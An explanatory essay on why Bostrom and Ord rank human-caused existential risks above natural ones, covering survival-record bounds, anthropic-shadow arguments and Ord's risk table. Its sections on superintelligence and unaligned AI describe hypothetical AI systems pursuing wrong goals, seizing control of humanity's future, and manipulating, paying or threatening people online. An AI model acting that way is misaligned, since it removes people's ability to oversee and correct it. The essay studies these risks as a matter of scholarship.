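# Anthropogenic existential risk: why Bostrom and Ord rank human-caused threats above natural ones

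## What the term means and how Bostrom first made the case

An anthropogenic existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential that comes from human activity, whether deliberate or accidental. Nuclear war is the usual example, because people built the weapons and a human decision or mistake would start it. Engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence are also anthropogenic risks. Natural existential risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions that could ruin harvests across the world, arise independently of human activity.

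Some risks have both natural and human causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give the example of a disease that emerges naturally and then spreads further because of modern technology. The totals for natural and human-caused risk therefore depend a little on how one classifies such cases.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both hold that human-caused existential risks are much larger than natural ones. Ord estimated the difference in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom had made the case eighteen years earlier, in the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk, though he claimed rather less than later summaries suggest.

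### The 2002 definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the group's members would suffer. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or at least find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good.

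| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom defined the existential category narrowly. He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover from any of them. He included an all-out war between the United States and Russia, since its effects might last. The category also covers outcomes with survivors, provided that neither they nor their descendants can ever regain what humanity lost. An existential catastrophe, meaning the event itself, is therefore a broader category than extinction. Many writers now use the term global catastrophic risk for the wider class of dangers that could do very great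 harm worldwide, permanent or not.

The third dimension is probability, and how Bostrom defined it matters for the ranking. He meant the best subjective estimate given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, some people worried that it might set off a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the explosion the first man-made existential risk because there was some subjective probability of disaster at the time.

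On this reading, a poorly understood technology carries some existential risk simply because nobody can show that it is safe. Asteroids carry much less of this added risk because astronomers can estimate how often they strike. This is a sensible way to make decisions, as Bostrom argues, but it makes new technology look somewhat riskier than natural hazards before anyone has examined a particular threat.

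### Four classes of outcome

Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, borrowing partly from T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, such as one caused by a terrorist's engineered virus. In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of beings with much longer lives and much greater abilities because of technology. For example, civilization might collapse, and the survivors might find that their ancestors had already burned the easily reached coal and oil.

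A shriek is a posthuman world that realizes only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable, such as one under a stable and repressive global regime. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization starts well, but evolutionary competition among its members slowly eliminates the things people value.

These classes sort risks by outcome rather than cause, so human-caused and natural risks can fall into the same class. An asteroid and an engineered virus both produce bangs. Among the whimpers, Bostrom lists conquest by an extraterrestrial civilization alongside the evolutionary scenario. In "technological arrest", one of his crunches, nobody is to blame because the step to posthumanity is simply too difficult.

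### The ranking of the bangs

Within each class Bostrom put the scenarios in rough order of probability. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and the list of bangs is the longest:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. Shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
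7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as a particle accelerator experiment gone wrong
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Seven of the eleven are plainly human-caused and two are natural. The remaining two, the simulation and the unforeseen, could fall on either side.

Bostrom argues for each of the leading entries by explaining how it could cause a catastrophe. For example, he thought mature nanotechnology would allow someone to build bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. If released maliciously, they could eat up the biosphere. He expected such a weapon to be considerably easier to make than a worldwide defence against it, and hard to regulate because it would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories.

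Bostrom was less sure that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He still ranked it second because nobody could be certain that the survivors would last. The climatic effects were poorly understood, future arms races might produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and people reduced to stone-age conditions might not survive.

Superintelligence, an artificial mind far cleverer than any human, comes fourth on Bostrom's list. He worried that people might give it the wrong goals by mistake. In his example, it is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. For the engineered virus, he could point to a real case. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and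 the work was soon published openly.

The asteroid entry, by contrast, includes a frequency. A body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly 1 chance in 5,000 per century. That figure overstates the danger, because Bostrom thought a body would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across to wipe out humanity, and a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one that astronomers spotted in time. The entries near the top of the list could not have a comparable frequency, because they involve events that have never happened and, in some cases, technologies that did not yet exist.

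Bostrom claimed that the biggest risks are human-caused, but he did not rank every human-caused threat above every natural one. Runaway global warming, which is human-caused, comes last of the eleven risks on his list, below asteroids. He imagined a self-reinforcing process like the one that may have overtaken Venus, and hoped that technology could counteract it before it became truly dangerous. He left out air pollution and the loss of biodiversity, both also human-caused, as too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, along with supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and solar flares. He offered the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion.

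### From the list to the claim

Near the end of the 2002 paper, Bostrom weighed the evidence and gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential catastrophe below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no end date, which makes the figure hard to compare with other estimates of the period. Bostrom (2009) later cited two of these, the philosopher John Leslie's 30% chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that the odds of surviving the twenty-first century are no better than even. Although the 2002 paper ranks human-caused threats above natural ones, it doesn't divide the 25% between them.

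Bostrom argued that the greatest existential risks over "a couple of centuries or less" appear to come from the activities of advanced technological civilizations. His reasoning has three steps.

Bostrom starts from his own lists of risks. He says that human activities produce the top risks in each of the four classes, and that the only significant exceptions are a simulation shutdown, the catch-all entries, asteroid or comet impact, and hostile extraterrestrials. He doesn't explain why he leaves out natural disease, which ranks ninth among the bangs, one place above asteroids. He may have considered it partly human-caused, since his entry on disease dwells on travel, the food trade and crowded cities.

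This step is weak evidence on its own, because the order of the lists reflects Bostrom's estimate of likelihood. A reader who doubts that self-copying robots are more likely than a new plague to end humanity will not be persuaded by his ranking them higher.

If natural hazards have not wiped out humanity in hundreds of thousands of years, "it could seem unlikely" that they will do so in the next century or two. The wording is deliberately tentative, for reasons explained below.

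The third step is the contrast with technology. Civilization is now doing things that nobody has done on Earth before, and it is gaining the ability to do many more. Bostrom thought that, apart from a species-destroying impact, humanity probably faced no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. Past survival is therefore no reason to expect that humanity will survive the new risks. Bostrom even wrote that people have no reason to doubt that their own inventions will destroy them.

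The lack of a record removes a reason for confidence about technology, but it isn't a reason for alarm. A bridge that opened this morning has no record of standing up, yet one would have to look at the drawings to judge whether it will fall. Similarly, any reason for alarm has to come from examining nanotechnology, viruses or superintelligence individually.

Bostrom seems to have seen this, because after setting out the contrast he warns against dismissing natural risks too quickly. He points to a possible selection effect. Only survivors can look back on a record of survival, so people would find a long one behind them even if most planets like ours had been sterilized. He thought the theory needed to settle the matter did not yet exist. He concludes that the most serious risks come from advanced civilization, but he bases this "on direct considerations", meaning the study of each threat,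 rather than on the survival record. Whether indirect considerations add support, he writes, "is an open question".

Bostrom did not intend the ranking as a case against technology. Under his definition, a humanity that never developed an advanced civilization would already have suffered an existential catastrophe, a "crunch" he calls technological arrest, so only technology offers some chance of avoiding one. That argument will persuade only readers who accept that remaining as we are would be a catastrophe, which is a value judgement that has little to do with hazards.

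### The 2013 restatement

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom moved the survival record to the front of his case. He argued that because humanity has survived natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, it is "prima facie unlikely" that any of them will destroy it within the next hundred. He then cited studies of asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts that reinforce this conclusion. He had treated the selection effect as an open problem in 2002, but now mentioned it only in a note, where he conceded that it weakens the argument "to some extent".

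Bostrom's argument about human-caused threats is the same as before. These are threats that "we have no track record of surviving", so the age of the species gives no strong grounds for optimism. He adds that examining particular scenarios "bears out the suspicion" that human activity accounts for the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future, and he singles out advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He also admits that much of the risk may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method can assign a precise probability. He reports that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were by then fairly typical among people who had looked into the question, though they relied heavily on subjective judgement. He again gives no numerical split between natural and human-caused risk.

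If an analysis finds that a disaster has a minute probability, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be far greater, and most of the real risk may then come from that possible error. Bostrom applies this reasoning to poorly understood natural phenomena as well as to new technology, so it is also a reason to distrust very low estimates for particular natural hazards.

The 2013 paper also renames the four classes as human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The new names still describe outcomes rather than causes.

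### How the Effective Altruism Forum uses the term

*Anthropogenic existential risk*, a topic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, defines the term as an existential risk "arising from intentional or accidental human activity" as opposed to underlying natural processes. Its examples are nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, fundamental physics research and risks that nobody has yet identified. Bostrom's earlier *Dinosaurs, dodos, humans?* (2009) used a looser wording, risks that arise "in some way from human activity", which would more readily include a natural disease spread by air travel.

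Humanity has so far survived both natural and human-caused risks, which puts an upper bound on how high each can be. But people have faced natural risks throughout their history and human-caused ones for only about a century, so the bound on natural risk is much lower. According to the EA Forum, this difference is "generally believed to warrant the conclusion" that human-caused risks are significantly higher.

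This inference is incomplete. A century of survival is equally compatible with a large human-caused risk and a tiny one, so other evidence is needed to decide between them. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom provided that evidence by studying each threat directly, a step the entry's short argument leaves out. The EA Forum's companion page, *Natural existential risk*, reaches the same ranking from the historical record, which gives a fairly good idea of how often natural disasters strike and makes extinction from them in any given century look unlikely. This argument also addresses only natural risks.

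The four works cited in the entry support it to different degrees. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) states that the greatest existential risks are anthropogenic and gives examples, but does not derive this from the survival record. On the same pages, he warns that life's long run of success on Earth is weak evidence about its prospects because of the selection effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 article "Securing posterity" is about a different question, which he describes in *The Risks of Stagnation* as whether economic growth is inherently risky. The statement that human-caused risk over the next century is about a thousand times the natural risk comes from Ord's *The Precipice*.

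The 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues comes closest to the entry's own reasoning. They calculate an upper limit on natural extinction risk from how long humanity has existed, and describe the result as an "indirect and partial test" of the hypothesis that human-caused risks are greater. A low enough natural risk implies that the human-caused risk is higher in relative terms, but their method cannot measure how high it is in absolute terms because it excludes human-caused risks.

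## Why a long survival record limits natural risk

Ord gave a simple version of the argument in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 540 million. Either humanity has been extraordinarily lucky or the natural risk is well below 1% per century.

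The argument doesn't need a complete list of hazards. Ord points out that scientists discovered many of the known natural threats only in the last hundred years, and they may well find more. But our ancestors lived with the undiscovered hazards too, so their survival limits how high the total natural risk could plausibly be.

Ord concludes that natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. This is a rough guide, since a species facing exactly that risk would still have a 37% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries.

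### The bounds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant chance of extinction per year, μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). Since humanity has survived t years, they use the same expression as the likelihood of μ, a measure of how well each possible rate fits humanity's survival so far. The likelihood is close to 1 for rates near zero and falls as the rate rises.

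To get an upper bound on μ, we choose the lowest likelihood we will accept for the survival record and solve for μ. A threshold of 0.1 gives μ = ln(10)/t, or about 2.3/t. For 200,000 years, that is 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 per year. A far more cautious threshold of one in a million gives about 13.8/t, or 1 in 14,000 per year.

A survival record ten times as long lowers the bound by a factor of ten. The genus *Homo*, which includes *Homo sapiens* and extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*, is about 2 million years old, so its record gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 per year.

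| Start of the record | Years | Bound per year (likelihood 0.1) | Same bound per century | Bound per year (likelihood one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 43,000 |
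| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 |

In the interview, Ord said that the total natural risk can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone does not support a figure that low, because the upper bound it gives, 1 in 870, is more than ten times higher. The record of the whole genus comes close to supporting it, but only if we assume that earlier human species faced at least as high an extinction rate as ours. Without that assumption, the figure has to be based on evidence about particular hazards or other animals.

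A likelihood of 0.1 for a given rate means that the record fits a rate near zero ten times better, not that there is a 10% chance of the rate being that high. Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone who started with strong reasons to expect a high rate might still expect one after considering the record.

The bound also applies to the average rate over the whole period, so a sharp rise in the last century would hardly affect it. If the risk has fallen instead, the bound still holds as an upper limit on the current risk. Ord thinks the risk from hazards such as eruptions probably has fallen. Humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, but they now live on many continents and grow many more kinds of crop.

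### Can survivors trust their own record?

A long survival record may be biased evidence because, as Bostrom worried in 2002, only survivors can look back on one. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence free of this bias in the age of the Earth. If catastrophes often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was hit. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike at most about once per billion years.

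In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out a mistake in the first version. If a hazard threatens planets only after they form, as asteroids do, late planets are as likely as early ones to survive long enough for observers to evolve, so we cannot infer the hazard's rate from Earth's formation date.

Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in their extended version, where they used the formation date to limit only the risk of vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and stop new planets from forming. For other hazards they used direct observations, such as the fact that none of the neighbouring planets has turned into a black hole. Their bound covers only events that sterilize a planet permanently. It excludes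 a disaster that would kill every human but spare the bacteria, and it excludes most human-caused disasters, so it is of limited use here.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address the selection effect for humans specifically. They suppose that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could date fossils and work out how long the species had survived. Then they calculate how well each extinction rate fits a 200,000-year record, given that humans survived long enough to pass the step. They try four models of how the step happens:

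- by chance, at a constant rate
- by chance, at a rate that rises over time, perhaps because populations grow
- through several chance steps in sequence
- after a fixed amount of time

In the constant-rate model, the bias is always small. Even if the step is extremely improbable, the likelihood changes only from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The bound of 1 in 87,000 per year loosens to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

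A high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step that produces observers typically takes a million. Nearly all such species die out before the step occurs, and the few that produce observers do so after only about 1,000 years, so those observers look back on a short record. People who look back on 200,000 years are therefore unlikely to be living with a high extinction rate.

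The bias can be larger if the rate rises or if several steps are necessary. With two steps, the lucky observers in the same example would see a record of only about 2,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, observers would expect to see a 200,000-year record only if about 16 or more steps were necessary. With 16 steps, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider unrealistic.

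The fixed-time model undermines the argument. If becoming observers always takes τ years, the likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 190,000 years, only 10,000 years count, and the bound at likelihood 0.1 is about 1 in 4,300 per year. If τ is the full 200,000 years, every extinction rate fits the record equally well.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that biological and cultural change always involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone willing to believe in that much luck should also accept that observers could have appeared unusually early. As evidence, they note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only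 about 45,000 years ago. This shows that the timing of cultural change can vary a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that science could have arrived 100,000 years sooner.

### Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that people underestimate catastrophic risks because of an "anthropic shadow", their name for the histories that would have left no one to observe them. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the survival record needs no correction, even in the fixed-time model.

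In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors would tend to find eruptions in only about 1 period in 11, because histories with more eruptions mostly end in extinction. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors observe.

Thomas accepts this arithmetic but denies that someone who finds eruptions in 1 period in 11 should multiply that rate by 5.5. Long survival is evidence against the higher rate. With a 50% chance of eruption per period, humanity would have about a 1 in 156,000 chance of lasting 20 periods, compared with about 18% if the chance were 1 in 11. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good estimate.

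Thomas finds the same problem in the 2019 models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and ask what the length of the record adds. But surviving that long is also evidence of a low extinction rate, μ. If one counts all the evidence, the likelihood is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that observers appear within t years. That chance doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels when one compares rates, and the original bounds still hold.

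The argument depends on a disputed assumption about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Thomas holds that people should reason about eruptions as they would about coin flips, even when the outcome affects how many people ever live, and expects some philosophers to disagree. Ord, who was cautious about the whole subject, told Wiblin and colleagues that his book does not rely on any theory about this kind of evidence, but that some theories would create difficulties for it if true.

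### Checks from other species and known hazards

Extinction rates of other species provide a check that depends much less on human survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1 in 5,600 per century for a single species. Another fossil estimate, 0.4 per million, comes to 1 in 25,000 per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 lies between the two.

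Other human species and their close relatives also lasted a long time. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median survival time for the group is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Our own ancestors probably helped drive some of these species extinct, so the rate of extinction from natural causes alone may have been even lower.

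Most known natural hazards are rare enough to be consistent with the bounds on extinction risk. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the vast lava flows called flood basalts occur once every 20 to 30 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

Large volcanic eruptions are the exception. By one estimate, eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen on average every 17,000 years. If each one wiped out humanity, our species would be very unlikely to have survived for 200,000 years. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, did not wipe out humanity. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the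 time.

### The record since 1945

The record for nuclear weapons and later technologies is much shorter. Applying the same formula to the 81 years since 1945, with a likelihood of 0.1, gives an annual risk of 2.3/81, or about 2.8%. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of going extinct within a century. Survival since 1945 therefore puts almost no upper limit on the risk over the next hundred years.

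A short record gives only a loose upper limit on a risk, which is easy to mistake for a high estimate. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) compares natural and human-caused risks using a standard rule for events that have never happened, which estimates their annual probability as one divided by three times the number of years without one. The rule gives about 1 in 600,000 for natural extinction over 200,000 years, and about 1 in 230 for extinction from nuclear weapons over the 77 years to 2022. The second figure is about 2,600 times the first only because the record is about 2,600 times shorter. Since the rule uses only the length of the record, it would give nearly the same figure for extinction from microwave ovens, which went on sale in the 1940s.

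Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the survival argument "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". In his view, people start with some idea of how dangerous various things are, and the long survival record lowers their estimate for asteroids but not for new technology. Separate arguments have to show that the human-caused risks are large, a step that the EA Forum's topic entry omits.

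Ord also thinks the survival record might be reassuring about human-caused disasters if humanity survived past disasters because it is resilient. That resilience should help against the new dangers too. The record would not be reassuring in this way if humanity survived because large asteroids rarely hit the Earth.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compare natural risk with the risk from nuclear war, an argument they admit is more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. On those odds, if 0.1% of nuclear wars caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk.

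However, 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year, and the 0.1% is an assumption. If we count no other danger, that year's risk averages about 1 in 240,000 per year over the 81 years since 1945. That is below both bounds from the record of *Homo sapiens* but above the bound of 1 in 870,000 from the whole genus.

### Natural hazards in a modern world

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, accepts that natural hazards have probably changed little over human history, but he objects that human society has changed enormously. The survival record shows that scattered groups of hunter-gatherers could survive eruptions and impacts, but it provides little information about how a civilization that depends on power grids and global trade would cope.

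Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023) write in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that a solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 would have done almost no harm to early humans, but today it could shut down power grids and disrupt supplies of water and food. They also put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about one in six. The last one, at Tambora in 1815, cooled European summers by 1 to 2°C.

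Such eruptions are clearly survivable, though. Ice cores show more than 160 eruptions in the past 10,000 years that released at least as much sulphur as Tambora. It is still unclear whether modern food supplies are more fragile than past ones.

Baum also points out that the survival record concerns extinction, not permanent collapse. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old. Applying the 2019 formula to that period gives an upper bound of about 1 in 4,300 per year, or 1 in 44 per century, on the probability of a natural disaster that ends civilization everywhere. This is far looser than any of the bounds on extinction.

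How much this matters depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think survivors very probably would in most cases, while Baum's earlier work with colleagues was less optimistic. Baum agrees that natural risk is probably small if collapse matters little in the long run. He does not calculate the risk, and claims only that it may be much larger than others have thought.

Disease is the hardest case for the survival argument. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Earlier analysts had concluded that such pandemics are rare, since history contains almost none. In Manheim's view, they ignored selection biases in the historical data and changes in the risk over time. A disease that once could have wiped out only a local population might now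 spread around the world through air travel.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make a natural hazard worse, but argue that their bounds still limit the natural part of the risk. A small asteroid impact, for example, might look like a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the original risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the bound from the genus *Homo*. If any risk is more than twice the bound, most of it must come from modern conditions.

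This reply keeps human-caused risk ranked above natural risk by counting the extra danger as human-caused. The ranking would therefore hold even if Baum is right that pandemics or eruptions are more dangerous than people think. The reply does not answer his point about collapse, because the bounds cover only extinction.

Ord makes a similar distinction, telling Wiblin and colleagues that he does not class pandemics as natural, even when the disease itself is, because human activity may have increased the risk and the survival argument no longer applies. He called this a convenient place to draw the line, since everything is natural in some sense. In the research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also groups natural pandemics with human-caused threats because human contact does so much to spread them.

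On this definition, the natural category contains only risks that the survival record shows to be low. That makes the ranking partly a matter of definition, but how natural pandemics are classified has little effect on it if Ord's estimate is right. He puts their risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, roughly the same as all his natural risks combined. Counting them as natural would about double the natural total and halve the gap, but anthropogenic risk would still be several hundred times higher.

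Baum sees a case for abandoning the distinction between natural and human-caused risks, because almost every natural scenario depends on how the hazard interacts with civilization. An analyst assessing the risk from a solar storm would study both the Sun and the power grid, and would not need to classify a resulting blackout as natural or human-caused.

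## How Ord reached one in six, almost all of it human-caused

The survival record limits natural risk but leaves human-caused risk open, so Ord had to judge each human-caused threat on its own evidence. Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* gives his chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next 100 years. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, records every row:

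| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
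| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

Like Bostrom, Ord includes catastrophes that leave survivors, either an irreversible collapse of civilization or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he dates a catastrophe to the point of no return. Climate change could therefore count within the century even if its worst effects came later.

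Ord's one in six estimate already assumes that people will respond to the danger. If the world mostly went on ignoring these risks, he would put the figure at about one in three. He expects near misses and visibly powerful technology to prompt action, so his estimates include a forecast about politics as well as judgements about technology.

Ord's caption warns that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), found even this surprisingly precise for the subject. Ord doesn't think the evidence in his book compels readers to accept his numbers. He gave them because calling a risk "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten. He writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can improve on his estimates.

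### Artificial intelligence

Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Ord gives about a 50% chance that someone creates something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He multiplies the two to get his 10% estimate of the risk from unaligned AI.

Ord could cite surveys for the 50%, in which both AI experts and the public gave about that figure. He had less evidence for the 20%. He starts by comparing humans with blackbirds and orangutans. Humans control their own future in a way these animals do not, because humans are more intelligent and better at communicating and working together. A more intelligent system would take away that advantage, and it could do so without robots. Stalin and Hitler each came to command a significant fraction of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating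 other people, and a system on the internet could also pay, threaten or entice people.

The analogy gives no number. Ord thinks the chance of losing control is at least 20%, mainly because the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. But people who expect trouble are more likely to choose that work, so their pessimism is weaker evidence than it looks.

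Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that 20% was a strong claim about an outcome that people would bring on themselves even though nobody wants it. Ord replied that the nuclear powers had built their arsenals knowing the danger. He also worried that people's estimates of the risk would vary, and that those with the lowest estimates would go ahead.

Ord thinks an AI system might keep humans alive, because they are the most interesting thing within its reach, and use them for its own ends. He doesn't claim that AI would cause extinction, but this outcome would still be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

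Aird points out that it is unclear what this row covers. The book focuses on a system that seizes control, but it also describes deliberate misuse of powerful AI and a gradual handover of power to machines. If the 1 in 10 figure excludes those scenarios, Ord's full estimate for AI would be higher.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a figure of 2% would not differ much from his own, since a little evidence can shift such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five. AI has advanced quickly since 2020, and if a reader now puts the chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity at 90% and keeps Ord's 20% for losing control, the figure rises to 18%.

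### Engineered pandemics

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, mainly because of intent. Evolution favours deadlier pathogens only when killing the host helps them spread, but a person could set out to cause as many deaths as possible.

Ord thinks that accidents in well-meant research contribute little to the 1 in 30. He guesses that, over the century, small groups that want to kill everyone contribute more than states at war. Such groups have few resources today, but he expects access to biotechnology to widen enormously, which raises the chance that somebody with that wish will be able to act on it. He accepts that the small number of such attempts in history is somewhat reassuring, but it would be weak evidence about a world in which a hundred times as many people had the ability to make one.

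Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, objects that the number of people able to develop tests and treatments will grow too. Both effects are plausible, but neither argument includes a figure. Intent is a good reason to rank engineered pandemics above natural ones, but it is equally consistent with the risk being 30 or 300 times as high.

This row is also unusually hard to check. Ord said he held back "quite a lot" about what might be most dangerous, to avoid helping anyone cause harm. He accepts that people shouldn't simply trust those who say they have heard frightening things.

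### Nuclear war and climate change

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, multiplying a 5% chance of full-scale war in the next century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He had expected a higher figure when he began his research.

The main known way nuclear war could cause extinction is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities darkens and cools the world. But Ord finds it hard to see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand or south-eastern Australia, where people could fish the surrounding ocean. He was most persuaded by the fact that scientists now working on nuclear winter don't suggest it could cause extinction, although one would expect them to be the most alarmed. Carl Sagan, who studied nuclear winter earlier, did think extinction was possible.

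The 2% is therefore mainly an allowance for what nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested nuclear winter, and they may have other effects that scientists haven't discovered. A future arms race might also produce arsenals many times larger than those of the Cold War, and fallout alone could then become an extinction risk.

The nuclear example from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues shows how much depends on such allowances. They put the risk of extinction from nuclear war in 1962 at 1 in 3,000, based on Kennedy's personal judgement that the odds of war were at least one in three and a guess that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. Using Ord's 2%, which also covers permanent collapse, would give 1 in 150 for the same odds of war. Ord's figure for a whole century is lower than that only because he thinks full-scale war is very unlikely.

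Ord had hoped to show that the existential risk from climate change was negligible, but found this harder than he expected. A paper in *Nature* had concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause runaway warming like that on Venus, the process Bostrom put last among his bangs. However, some models suggest that a related process, the moist greenhouse effect, might be possible, and it could add about 40°C.

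Ord doesn't expect either to happen, but he can't rule them out with much confidence. The Earth has been much hotter in the past, which is some reassurance. But records of ancient climates are unreliable, the continents were once arranged differently, and today's rate of warming may be unprecedented. Like his estimate for nuclear war, his 1 in 1,000 estimate reflects doubt about the science more than any established route to extinction.

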